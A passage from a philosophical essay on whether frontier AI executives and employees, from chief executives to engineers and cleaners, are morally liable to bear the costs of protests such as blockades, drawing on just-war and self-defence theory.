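Altman and Musk backed Amodei the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (Yeni Şafak, 2026) quoted Hassabis as saying that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward".

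In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for binding laws and said that in the meantime Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. UA.News, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), noted that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by going public eleven days before Amodei's essay appeared.

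### The case against him

The argument that such a person is liable to protest costs has four premises:

- **Control:** he directs work that may cause a catastrophe, and he could slow it.
- **Knowledge:** he knows that it may.
- **Imposition:** the catastrophe would fall on people who have not accepted the risk and have done nothing to make themselves liable to it.
- **Alternative:** he could do something else that would put those people at much less risk.

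If all of this is true, he is responsible for wrongfully endangering people, and protesters do not wrong him by imposing proportionate costs that help reduce the danger.

The chief executive's control over the company makes it easier to justify targeting him than anyone else there. By approving a training run, he meets even Lim's high causal threshold. His control also helps meet the requirement that the costs imposed do some good, because he can delay the whole project if he gives way to pressure, whereas locking an engineer out delays only her own work by a morning. But the argument doesn't support violence against him any more than against her, because the company would replace either of them.

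When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. This suggests that he had more power than his formal position gave him, but also that a chief executive who tried to stop the work might lose the staff his power depends on.

Google DeepMind shows why control and knowledge have to belong to the same person. Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job in August 2026, in a restructuring that *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) links to model delays and high-profile departures. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026), he became DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Sundar Pichai, who heads Google. A protester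 who quotes Hassabis's warnings is therefore quoting someone who no longer runs the laboratory. Pichai has authority over the laboratory, and he said in June 2025 that he thought the underlying risk was pretty high, though he was optimistic that people would rally to meet it.

Ferzan's account depends on the knowledge premise, whereas McMahan's can do without it.

The imposition premise looks the most secure of the four. Tadros notes that a boxer who agrees to a fight isn't liable to be hit, because he has waived his right by consenting. Nobody has asked most people whether they consent to frontier AI, and using a chatbot to write emails isn't agreeing to a risk of extinction. Amodei himself writes that society must have a say in how AI is used.

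### If we don't, someone worse will

Executives usually answer by denying that they have a better alternative. Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He calls Anthropic's middle way a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals have to compete with it on safety. In the November essay he gives an example from hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice.

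This is a lesser-evil justification. A chief executive who offers it concedes that the company exposes people to a risk they did not accept, and claims that they would face a much greater risk if the company withdrew.

A careful company that joins the race to build frontier AI makes everyone safer only if it lowers its rivals' risk by more than the risk it adds. As an invented example, suppose that without the company, its rivals would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it joins, its own systems have a 5 percent chance of causing one, but its influence cuts the rivals' chance to 12 percent. Assuming at most one catastrophe can happen, the total is now 17 percent, so joining has made everyone safer. But if the extra competition makes the rivals hurry, and their chance falls only to 16 percent, the total is 21 percent and joining has made things worse. The company is just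 as careful in both cases, so its chief executive has to show how it affects its rivals, not only that it is the most careful.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the effect is bad. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by racing there itself, and that the safety standard it is pulling them up to is still woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. If so, the defence may justify staying close to the frontier but not trying to lead it.

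The companies' business dealings also count against it. *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk for data-centre capacity. Engadget reported that Google plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. A company can buy from a competitor and still be more careful, but if it stays in the race because its rivals are dangerous, paying one of them for computing power needs some explanation.

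### Whether a justified person can be liable

Suppose the careful company does reduce the danger, as the defence claims. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is justified in threatening innocent people can be liable to what those people do to stop him. McMahan's main example is a five-person bomber crew in a humanitarian war. Destroying a military target will save 100 innocent civilians, but the explosion will also kill five innocent villagers. McMahan thinks the mission is justified and that this exempts the crew from liability. In his view, the villagers keep their right not to be killed, but the good the crew will do overrides it. He concludes that the villagers may not shoot the crew down.

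Many people find that hard to accept, since the villagers have done nothing except live near a target. Critics of McMahan ask how people who have forfeited nothing could lose the right to defend themselves. In their variation, 500 other villagers, each with an anti-aircraft gun, are ready to defend the five. If shooting at a justified crew makes a person liable, the crew may kill all 500 to save 100, which seems monstrous. The critics conclude that the crew are liable even though they act rightly.

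McMahan replies that if the crew were liable, outsiders could shoot them down too, and the crew would have no right to defend themselves. His critics answer that even without a right of self-defence, the crew could defend themselves as the lesser evil, to complete a mission that saves 100 lives. I find the critics more persuasive on the 500 villagers, but neither side can easily explain the original case.

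If the executive is right about the race, McMahan's view implies that protesters who imposed costs on him would wrong him unless they had some other justification, while the view of McMahan's critics implies that they would not. But even if he is liable, protesters would have a strong reason not to slow his company alone, because in the invented example that would raise everyone's risk from 17 percent back towards 20.

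The villagers die so that other people can live, whereas everyone at risk from the careful company is also safer because of it. That makes the executive's position better than the crew's, and closer to that of a doctor who gives a risky treatment for a deadlier disease. A doctor normally needs consent, however. Tadros notes that when a patient is unconscious, we often go by what she would have chosen, but governments could ask the public what it wants.

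The other difference is that protesters may want all companies to slow down, not just one. Even if a company is justified in continuing to build while others do, that does not justify resisting a slowdown that applies to everyone. A protest for such a slowdown need not undo any of the good the careful company does.

A person can also be justified and still owe something, as Rodin's rescuer does. If Tadros is right that liability can come from an enforceable duty, an executive who rightly exposes people to danger might have a duty to put up with small burdens for their sake, such as outside inspection or a noisy crowd at his office. He could then be liable to those burdens without having done anything wrong. This position seems to me the most plausible, though it supports liability only to small burdens.

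### If he is wrong, and if they all say it

Suppose the defence is false but the executive has good reason to believe it. He would then resemble the homeowner with the shotgun. McMahan would still hold him liable, but to bear a smaller cost because he has an excuse. Ferzan probably would not hold him liable, and neither would Quong if Clark reads him correctly.

How reasonable the belief is depends partly on how Amodei came to hold it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that the commercial race is a recipe for the worst outcomes and points out that Amodei's company is winning it. This doesn't show that Amodei is mistaken, but someone who has billions of dollars riding on a belief, and who acts on it at other people's risk, should try hard to have it checked by somebody with less to gain. Embedded evaluators could check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments,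 but as Amodei describes their job, it doesn't include asking whether Anthropic should be racing.

History gives some reason for doubt, because distrust of existing AI companies helped to produce OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They co-founded OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which they meant to be more careful. Musk fell out with OpenAI, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause, and announced xAI less than four months later as an alternative.

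The companies cannot all be the most careful one, but each may be right that it would make things worse by leaving. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if every company races, 21 percent if any one drops out, and 5 percent if they all slow down together. Each executive can truthfully say that he reduces the risk by staying, but together they are imposing 15 percentage points of avoidable risk. So each is justified in not stopping alone, but not in refusing an agreement to slow down together.

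It is therefore crucial whether the others are willing to slow down. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* also warned that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so people near the top of the companies accepted this description of their situation. After 12 September, it became harder for any of the executives to say that the others would refuse.

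Amodei and Altman disagree about what still stands in the way of coordination. Amodei thinks some forms of it would be legally difficult without government support. His worry has some basis, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. But *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Altman wrote on 13 September that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. If Altman is right, at least some coordination is already possible for all of them. An agreement among American companies would still leave out China, and *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (Diario TI, 2026) reports that Amodei still considers a complete halt neither viable nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first. That is a reason to keep some lead over China, but it gives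 much less support to racing other American companies at full speed.

### Other things executives can say

Amodei often begins with the benefits. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. This defence is an objection to the imposition premise, because it implies that the risk is worth taking for the people who face it. Rodin thinks it is hard to know how to measure a threatened harm when the act that threatens it also brings benefits.

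About 60 million people die every year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent 40 million of those deaths, and that going more slowly would delay this by a year. Forty million is about half a percent of the world's population, so the delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the chance of everyone dying by more than about half a percentage point. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Someone who believes that, and who thinks extinction is a real possibility, will find it hard to argue that AI's benefits justify refusing a delay, though they are a much better argument against stopping forever.

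Executives can also say that the work is legal, but this doesn't answer the charge of moral liability, because the soldiers McMahan holds liable also act within the law. At most, legality suggests the public has accepted the risk through its institutions, and a legislature that hasn't yet dealt with a new technology hasn't approved of it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the meeting of AI and politics to hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Someone who thinks lawmakers are this slow can't take the absence of a law as their approval.

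The appeal to shareholders is a challenge to the control premise, on the grounds that an executive isn't free to slow down with other people's money. A board can replace him, but his investors have no right to endanger strangers, so they cannot give him one. The companies' recent decisions also don't support the idea that he has no choice. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public this year because it would be "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety. Parekh (2026) reports in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced the delay and his other measures. One morning's share price proves little, but a chief executive who had no freedom to slow down would not expect it to rise.

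Support for regulation is a more serious defence. An executive can use it to challenge the alternative premise by saying that only a law can slow all the companies and that he is doing his best to get one passed. Amodei's proposals in November were fairly demanding. He wants regulators to have the power to block the training or release of dangerous models, and he does not want regulation to shield companies from civil liability. Unlike someone who lobbies against such rules, he is trying to end the situation that endangers people.

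Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one, but Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. Amodei can answer that a company that waited 90 days while others waited none would lose its influence, and that he presents the voluntary measures as experiments. People who think taxes should be higher don't usually send the government extra money, and few would call them insincere for that. But keeping their money doesn't expose anyone to a danger they have warned about. If safety requires 60 days, Amodei's argument about competitors has to justify a wait that is 46 days shorter.

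### Whether the warning makes it worse

An executive's published warnings of catastrophe are his critics' best evidence that he knew the risk, which is what Ferzan's test concerns. He can't plead ignorance later, and his warnings also help protesters show that their own fear is reasonable.

A chief executive who warns the public of catastrophe and keeps building is surely less to blame than one who runs his company the same way and privately believes the same thing about the risk, but denies any danger. The denial makes it harder for people to protect themselves. The warning proves that the executive knows about the risk, and that knowledge makes him more culpable. Speaking up makes him somewhat less so, depending on whether the warning gives people a chance to refuse. A surgeon should explain the risks and then wait for the patient's answer. If he operates without waiting, the explanation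 has done the patient little good.

Musk's case shows that a warning excuses little if the person giving it doesn't act on it. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Curiosity is not a lesser-evil justification, so that remark would be a poor defence of the 10 or 20 percent risk, though he may have better reasons.

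Some critics think the warnings are marketing. The Indian Express reported that the technology investor David Sacks, among others, questioned Amodei's motives in September. An executive who doesn't believe his own warnings may be deceiving the public, but those warnings don't prove that he is knowingly running the risk. So protesters who cite Amodei's 25 percent estimate against him have to assume that he means it. They would then also have to take seriously his reasons for building anyway, even if they reject them.

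Protesters also have a practical reason not to treat candour as an aggravating factor. If they blockade the executives who talk about the danger and leave alone those who play it down, executives will learn to say less. That would be bad for everyone who relies on them to know what is happening inside the companies, including the protesters.

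## The engineer, the office cleaner and how much contribution is enough

Most of the people a chained door would keep out have little of a chief executive's control over the company, and few of them have told the public that its work might end in catastrophe. They might include a pretraining engineer, who works on the long first stage of building a model; a new hire, who writes code for the company's chat product; a recruiter; a security guard; and an office cleaner. If the protesters are right that the company wrongfully endangers people, the engineer surely adds more to the danger than the cleaner does. It is much harder to say how much more, or how much is enough to make someone liable to lose a morning's work.

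### Guns and food

Armies depend on civilian workers in much the same way. In *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War* (2009), the philosopher Cécile Fabre considered the workers who supply an army with weapons and transport, and those who supply it with food, shelter, protective clothing and medical care. The usual reason for treating these groups differently comes from the political theorist Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the classic modern defence of sparing civilians. Walzer thought an enemy could attack munitions workers in their factories because they make what soldiers need to fight, but not farmers, who make what soldiers, like everyone else, need to live.

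By this test the pretraining engineer is like someone who makes guns, since nobody needs a pretraining engineer except to have a trained model. The cleaner is like someone who supplies food, because any office needs cleaning. A recruiter who finds people to train models supplies something the company needs as an AI company, but one who fills posts in the canteen does not. The guard is like the cleaner if he only protects the office, but he may also be keeping thieves away from the models, which makes everyone safer if the thieves would be more reckless than the company.

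The new hire is the hardest to judge. His code endangers nobody directly, but subscriptions to the chat product help to pay for the next training run. If earning money for the company were enough to make him liable, its customers would be liable too. The case for holding him liable is stronger if he works on a programming assistant that the company's own engineers use. Amodei says that AI systems now help to build their successors, so code written for customers can also speed up the next model.

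The test sorts jobs by what they supply, and it is not obvious why that should matter to the people in danger. An army needs food as well as shells to keep fighting. Defenders of civilians often reply that a farmer's contribution to a war is too small or too remote to make him liable. Beebee and Kaiserman examine this reply in *Causal Contribution in War*, and on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere they explain why it cannot distinguish one kind of work from another. Driving munitions to the front, giving medical care or tightening the screws on a tank engine may each add a great deal to a threat on one occasion and very little on another. Similarly, a technician who repairs a data centre's cooling during a large training run may do more for the next model than an engineer whose experiment contributes nothing to it.

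The philosopher Carolina Sartorio has a more radical objection. In *More of a Cause?* she asks whether causal contributions come in degrees, and in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, on Justice Everywhere, she answers that they do not. If she is right, and the cleaner and the engineer both contribute to the danger, neither contributes more than the other. She concludes that anyone who wants to tell them apart has to find some other difference between them, not that they must be equally liable.

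### One danger and 4,000 staff

Sartorio's claim sounds hard to believe, but an invented example shows that people who talk about the size of a contribution may be measuring quite different things. A project with 4,000 staff has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people, so it would kill 1,000 people on average.

The simplest method is to divide the deaths equally, which makes everyone, including the cleaner and the engineer, responsible for 0.25. It might be fairer to divide them by how much each person's work contributes to the danger. If 400 people train the models and account for four-fifths of the danger, each of them is responsible for 2 deaths, and each of the other 3,600 for about 0.06.

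Someone who thinks about replaceability will instead ask what difference it makes that this particular person does the job. If the engineer left and the company hired someone 5 percent less productive, the danger would fall by 5 percent of her share, or 0.0125 deaths on an equal division. If the cleaner's replacement would be just as good, the cleaner makes no difference. Finally, if responsibility is joint, each of the 4,000 is responsible for all 1,000 deaths, because each has joined in a project that causes them.

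To decide who is liable, we also need thresholds. Suppose a person is liable to a three-hour delay if she is responsible for at least a thousandth of a death, and to losing her job if she is responsible for at least a tenth of one.

| Way of counting | Engineer's deaths | Cleaner's deaths | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 0.25 | 0.25 | Both liable to both costs |
| Shares weighted by work | 2 | 0.06 | Engineer liable to both, cleaner only to the delay |
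| Difference made, given a replacement | 0.0125 | 0 | Engineer liable only to the delay, cleaner to neither |
| Joint responsibility | 1,000 | 1,000 | Both liable to both, and perhaps to much worse |

The engineer's work is the same in every row, but the figure for her varies by a factor of 80,000. A protester and an engineer could agree about every fact, including the chance of catastrophe, and still disagree completely about whether the engineer is liable.

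The replacement method is a poor account of responsibility, though it may appeal to engineers. If every one of the 4,000 has a replacement who is 5 percent less productive, their shares add up to 50 deaths, and nobody answers for the other 950. A hired killer could use the same reasoning to say that he did almost nothing wrong because somebody else would have taken the contract. Munro's doctoral thesis, *Should Citizens Pay for the Costs of Their State's Unjust Actions?* (2015), discusses a similar puzzle about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Munro thinks British citizens should pay towards repairing the damage, even though almost any voter can say that his own vote changed nothing, and it seems like common sense that people are responsible only for what they could have changed.

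Replaceability matters more to what a protest can achieve than to whether the engineer is liable. If the company can replace her within a month, driving her out of her job prevents almost no harm. A blockade is a little different because the company can't replace her the same day, but it can let her make up the work that evening.

The figure of 0.0125 also depends on who replaces the engineer. If the company hires him from a rival, the rival loses an engineer and the total danger may fall by more. If it hires him from a bank, the danger doesn't fall by this extra amount. And if he is less careful than she is, her leaving makes everyone less safe. An engineer who says her replacement would be less careful may be right, but she has an obvious motive for believing it.

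Helen Frowe comes closest to defending the last row of the table. In *Defensive Killing* (2014), she holds that the harm we may do to a contributor depends on the size of the threat he contributes to, not on how much he contributes. McMahan objects with a case in which a thousand malicious people each cause a victim a barely noticeable pain, and together put her in agony. On Frowe's view, if the victim may kill one person to stop him causing all that agony, she may also kill any of the thousand merely to remove his tiny part of it. McMahan then imagines someone who adds the same tiny pain to the agony of a kidney stone. Killing him would be wildly disproportionate, and McMahan can't see why it should matter whether the rest of the pain comes from a stone or from other people. He concludes that both the total harm and the individual's own part must count. That seems right, but it leaves open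 how to combine 1,000 with 0.0125.

### Taking part

Bazargan (2013), in *Complicitous Liability in War*, gives a different reason for holding people answerable for more than they cause. In one example, a mastermind hires five people to rob a bank, and all of them know that the plan includes killing the witnesses. One of them, a look-out on a balcony above the bank, falls asleep and adds nothing to the robbery, which would have gone ahead without a look-out. A stranger overhears the plan on the radio and can stop the killings only by shooting her, because her fall into the street will make the others give up. Bazargan thinks the stranger may shoot her, though it would be wrong to shoot a passer-by for the same purpose.

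Bazargan explains this by the look-out's role. Someone who willingly takes on a role meant to help a group do something shares responsibility for what the group does, even if she turns out to be no use. Her motives matter little. A soldier who cares only about his pay still takes part in the war as long as he means to do his job. The more a role is meant to contribute, the more responsible its holder is for the result. This is why Bazargan thinks a useless soldier on the unjust side can be liable to be killed while a taxpayer who contributes just as much is not.

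This view ranks the AI company's staff roughly as one would expect. The new hire can't excuse himself by saying that his code never reached a customer, or that he only came for the salary. The engineer's role exists to produce the model, so she is responsible for a great deal even if all her experiments fail. The cleaner's role is expected to add very little to the model, so she is responsible for very little, even on a day when her work happens to matter.

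The bank robbery gives this only limited support, because the robbers plan to kill people and nobody at an AI company has joined a plan to cause a catastrophe. Protesters have to rely on the weaker claim that staff share responsibility for a risk the company foreseeably imposes in pursuing its aims. Bazargan's principle can cover this, since it extends to what members of a group foreseeably do to further its goals. But our intuitions about a look-out for murderers are limited evidence about a programmer whose colleagues are trying to build something useful and may fail to control it.

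Outsourcing raises a further problem. A cleaner employed by the AI company has a role in that company, while one employed by a cleaning firm with 40 clients has a role in the firm and may not know which of her buildings houses the AI company. If they clean the same corridor, it is hard to believe that one is more liable than the other. Bazargan could say that both roles are too marginal to matter, which is plausible for cleaners but not for a contractor who writes training code.

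McMahan has suggested that the look-out is liable because she is culpable, so we need not appeal to the group. Bazargan replies that, on this view, it would be permissible to kill someone who had attempted a murder and failed, if doing so would prevent an unrelated murder on the other side of the world. The view would also allow protesters to burden a reckless engineer at a failed company to slow down a rival she has never worked for. If her liability rests on complicity instead, it extends only to the project she joined. Christie, in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, agrees with Bazargan that a person need not have caused a threat to be liable, and asks instead whether she is responsible for an effort to contribute to it.

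### People who pose no threat

Frowe thinks bystanders, who play no causal part in a threat, can't be liable to harm, because they have done nothing to forfeit their rights. Harming them needs a lesser-evil justification. But her idea of a threat is fairly broad. In one case philosophers use to discuss her view, a cart is rolling downhill towards Vicky, and a man sitting on the path blocks her escape. Frowe counts him as an indirect threat, though he never touched the cart. A guard who clears protesters from the company's door is somewhat like him, but only if the protest would have helped people escape the danger.

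Christian Barry argues in *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability* that some bystanders can be liable too. He imagines Abel, who had nothing to do with the cart but stands next to a button that would raise a fence in front of Vicky. Abel knows this and does not press it. Barry thinks Abel becomes responsible for the threat's continuing, because Vicky's predicament now results partly from his failure to do something easy that he was required to do. If she could save herself only by bruising his finger, she would not wrong him by doing so. He may even be liable to a greater cost than he would have borne by pressing the button, since it is his fault that saving her now requires a greater one.

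Very few people at an AI company have a button like Abel's. A payroll clerk might, if she learned that the company had hidden a failed safety test and she could tell a regulator anonymously. Her work adds almost nothing to the danger, but if she kept quiet for no good reason, she would have a weaker complaint against the protesters than a careful engineer who knew nothing about the test. Barry expects few bystanders to be liable in practice, because the situation is rarely clear to them and they can rarely help with so little sacrifice.

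In the draft paper *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, Tadros says that even an innocent bystander can be liable to a small harm. In one example, Veronica and Wilma each write to a hit man, asking him to kill Dan. Veronica's letter reaches him, but Wilma's gets lost in the post. Irene, who is not involved, is nearby when the hit man finds Dan. If Dan can survive only by forcing Irene to stop the hit man, which would harm her slightly, Tadros thinks Dan does not wrong her, because she has an enforceable duty to rescue him.

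Tadros uses the case to argue that culpability and causation each matter in their own right. Wilma is as culpable as Veronica but caused nothing, and Irene is neither culpable nor a cause. He thinks no simple formula for liability will work, because liability often follows from enforceable duties, and our duties have many sources. In the later *Causal Contributions and Liability* (2018), he was mostly sceptical that the size of a person's contribution makes an important difference to how much harm she is liable to suffer.

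Cases like Irene's give protesters little support, though, because Irene stops the killer, while a cleaner who spends the morning on the pavement doesn't stop anyone.

### The responsibility dilemma

The problem of where to set the threshold is best known from the ethics of war. Seth Lazar's *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010) argues that McMahan can't consistently hold both that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause are liable to be killed and that nearly all civilians on their side are not. A Nimitz-class aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 and only 60 to 80 aircraft, so most of the crew only help others to fight. Armies also include cooks and mechanics, and many soldiers who could fire their weapons never do. If contributions this small are enough to make soldiers liable to be killed, they are also enough to make taxpayers liable, or the teacher who taught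 a gunner mathematics, and that opens the way to total war.

Raising the threshold to protect the teacher also protects many soldiers. The other side cannot tell which soldiers are above it, because a pilot who bombs a position knows nothing about the people in it. Lazar concludes that nobody could then fight a just war in practice, and calls this result contingent pacifism. He adds that McMahan avoids the dilemma only by holding soldiers to a stricter standard than civilians, accepting few excuses from soldiers while hardly requiring any from civilians.

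Protesters face the same dilemma outside an AI company. A low threshold for contribution includes the engineer and the cleaner, the baker who sells them lunch, the customers whose subscriptions pay for training, and anyone whose pension fund owns shares in Google. McMahan's account includes some quite remote contributors. Lazar notes that it makes a gunsmith responsible for a murder when she legally sold the gun to someone she had no reason to suspect, because selling guns puts others at risk. Someone who sells chips to an AI company knows much more than the gunsmith did about what his customer will do with them.

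If liability requires a large contribution, only the chief executive and perhaps a few dozen people who direct the research are liable. The other engineers can say that they are among thousands and that the company could manage without any one of them. Because a blockade stops everyone, it would then mostly burden people who are not liable.

Protesters may also be unable to find out who is above the threshold, because the companies don't publish who does what. Munro argues that people can become liable by culpably depriving victims of evidence about who is responsible for a harm. If so, managers who hid the names of those responsible to protect them from criticism might be liable. But companies have good reasons to keep this information private, including the safety of their staff, and a manager who acts for those reasons is not culpable.

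### Fitting the threshold to the cost

Lazar's dilemma is about killing, which can't be made milder for a cook than for a gunner. Protesters can impose costs as small as they choose, which suggests setting a different threshold of contribution for each cost. A small contribution might then make someone liable to lose a morning, while only a large and blameworthy one would make them liable to serious harm.

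Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, defends a version of this for minimally responsible contributors, who freely contribute to a wrongful threat but are blameless or nearly so. The usual example is a careful driver who hits black ice and is about to kill a pedestrian. On the Simple Account, the driver is liable to be killed if nothing less will stop the car. On the Complex Account, which Bazargan prefers, the maximum harm she can be liable to rises with her responsibility for the threat. She is liable to a painful pinch if that would stop the car, but she is not liable to be killed, even if nothing else would stop it.

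Some philosophers think it unfair to hold the driver liable even to the pinch, since she did everything morality asked of her. Bazargan answers with the case of an injured walker who breaks into an empty cabin for bandages. The walker acts rightly but still owes the owner for the window and the supplies. If someone who acts permissibly can be liable to pay, it is hard to see why a blameless person could never be liable to a small preventive harm. This matters for an engineer who sincerely thinks the models are safe, because she may be no more to blame than the driver.

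The idea extends beyond individual self-defence. Michael Gross, who writes on military ethics, has argued that civilians who support a war effort without fighting can be liable to non-lethal harm, and that the limit on this harm depends on what they contribute. Someone who provides financial or logistical help might be liable to detention or the loss of property. Applied to AI, Gross's approach would permit protesters to burden a recruiter without implying that they could treat her like a soldier.

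Scaling leaves the first half of the dilemma in place but makes it easier to accept. If a very small contribution is enough to make someone liable to lose a morning, a great many people are liable, including the baker and the customers. That is much less alarming than making them liable to be killed. Protesters also gain little from this, because they still have to show that burdening these people reduces the danger, and chaining a bakery shut would not slow down a training run.

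How much someone must contribute to be liable has to depend on how much they would lose, but protesters control only the tactic. A cleaner on an hourly contract may lose more from a blockade than a salaried engineer, so the person who contributes less may bear more, which is the opposite of what the Complex Account allows. These losses also add up. A three-hour blockade every week for a year takes 156 hours from each person, or nearly four working weeks. Someone who adds very little to the danger may be liable to one blockade without being liable to all 52.

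McMahan's work on defending property suggests how protesters should respond. In an example Lazar describes, a thief is about to take your vase. You could certainly stop him by breaking a bottle over his head or by tackling him, which would hurt him less but leave you bruised. Kicking his shins would hurt him least but might fail. If he is fully to blame, you may use the bottle. If he is only minimally responsible, you should prefer a gentler method, even if it is less reliable or you have to bear some of the harm yourself. A padlock is like the bottle because it is reliable and puts no burden on the protesters while it holds. People who sit in the doorway and accept arrest bear some of the burden themselves, which is another reason to prefer a human line to a padlock when most of the staff are minimally responsible.

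The greatest difficulty with scaling is that the feared harm is so large. Lazar doubts that a limit based on responsibility can hold when enough is at stake, because McMahan himself says that a very slight difference in responsibility can be decisive when the threat is grave. Bazargan's limit is firmer, but it limits only what a person is liable to. Bazargan accepts that the pedestrian may kill the driver, because harm beyond the driver's liability can be justified as the lesser evil. With a million lives at risk, the lesser-evil justification might seem to permit almost anything.

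So the Complex Account does not by itself rule out seriously harming the engineer. Doing so is unjustified because the company would replace her. The pedestrian saves his life by stopping the car, but harming one of 4,000 staff would not set the project back. The same argument weakens the case for the blockade, but making her lose a morning needs far less justification than seriously harming her.

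### Junior and senior staff

Job titles give some idea of how much a person adds to the danger, but seniority within a team can matter more, partly because senior people have more discretion. The head of pretraining can delay a run or ask for another month of tests, while an engineer two years out of university works on the problems she is given. Bazargan-Forward (2017), the same philosopher under a later surname, argues in *Complicity* that one person can be liable for another's wrong to the extent that she authorises him to act at her behest. A senior manager may therefore answer for what her whole team does on her instructions, while a junior engineer, who has authorised nobody, answers mainly for her own work and for taking part.

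Senior staff are also likely to know more. They see test results and hear the arguments about whether a model is ready, whereas a new hire may know little more about the danger than a careful newspaper reader. But Barry points out that someone can be innocent when he starts a threat and become responsible for it later, if he discovers what is happening and could easily stop but doesn't. So ignorance is a weaker excuse in a new hire's third year than in his first week, even if he has the same job. Senior people can also hold mistaken views for good reasons, so seniority is at best evidence of what someone knows.

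High pay does not by itself add to a threat, since an engineer who earned half as much for the same work would endanger people just as much. But pay affects how heavy a burden is, because a well-paid person hardly notices three lost hours. It also gives the engineer a share in the benefits of the work, which matters on Lai and Lim's view of who is responsible for an injustice. And it makes leaving easier, because a person with savings can afford to be out of work for a year.

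Frowe thinks that someone isn't responsible for a threat if she reasonably believes that not posing it would cost her more than she is morally required to bear. That limit depends on the size of the threat and on how directly she poses it. Someone who poses an indirect threat must accept more than trivial costs to avoid doing so, but not high ones. Most AI staff would count as indirect threats if they count as threats at all.

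Immigration rules can make it very hard to resign. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa who leaves her job normally has at most 60 days to find another employer to sponsor her, change her status or leave the country. If she has children at school, resigning may mean uprooting the whole family. Shares usually vest over several years, so a senior researcher who resigns may lose far more money than a junior one, perhaps millions of dollars. But losing a fortune she doesn't yet have, while keeping a comfortable income, is a weaker excuse for staying than having to leave the country. If the amount of money lost were an excuse in itself, a company could excuse its staff by paying them more.

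If the engineer's departure from the invented project would prevent 0.0125 deaths, resigning does about as much good as raising a stranger's chance of survival by 1 in 80. Most people would not think she had to give up her home in the country for that, though they might think she had to take a somewhat less interesting job. If she is instead the head of pretraining and her departure would prevent two deaths, even losing a lot of shares looks like a poor excuse for staying.

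The cleaner may be able to leave more easily than the engineer, because she may find a similar job nearby at similar pay. But if her replacement would be just as good, her leaving would prevent nothing. Being able to leave easily makes a person more responsible only if she had a reason to leave, and on Bazargan's view the cleaner's reason is very weak because her part in the project is so slight.

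Frowe's test seems too generous to the engineer on a visa. If resigning is a greater burden than morality requires her to bear, she isn't responsible for the threat, and so she isn't liable to any harm, including a three-hour delay. But she may stay in her job because resigning would be a great burden, and the delay is a very small one. Tadros's approach handles this better because it makes her liability depend on what she has a duty to bear, and not only on whether she had to quit. She could have a duty to give up a morning for the people her work endangers, if that would do them some good, even if she has no duty to leave the country for them.

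## The researcher who believes the risk is worth taking

The engineer on a visa can say that leaving her job would be too great a sacrifice. Many of her colleagues would not want that excuse, because they think the work is good. Suppose a researcher has read the arguments that AI could kill everyone and found most of them weak. She puts the chance at one in 500 over the next 20 years, and she expects AI to cure diseases that now kill tens of millions of people a year. She could easily find another job. Whether she is liable to bear the costs of protest depends on whether people are liable when they take reasonable risks with other people's lives and turn out to be wrong.

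She may have misread her evidence, which supported a risk much higher than one in 500. Or she may have read it correctly and been unlucky. The philosopher Derek Parfit calls an act permissible in the evidence-relative sense if it would be permissible supposing that the beliefs our evidence gives us decisive reason to hold were true. If one in 500 is the right figure and the benefits justify that risk, her work is permissible in this sense even if it will lead to a catastrophe, though it would then be wrong relative to the facts.

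### The conscientious driver

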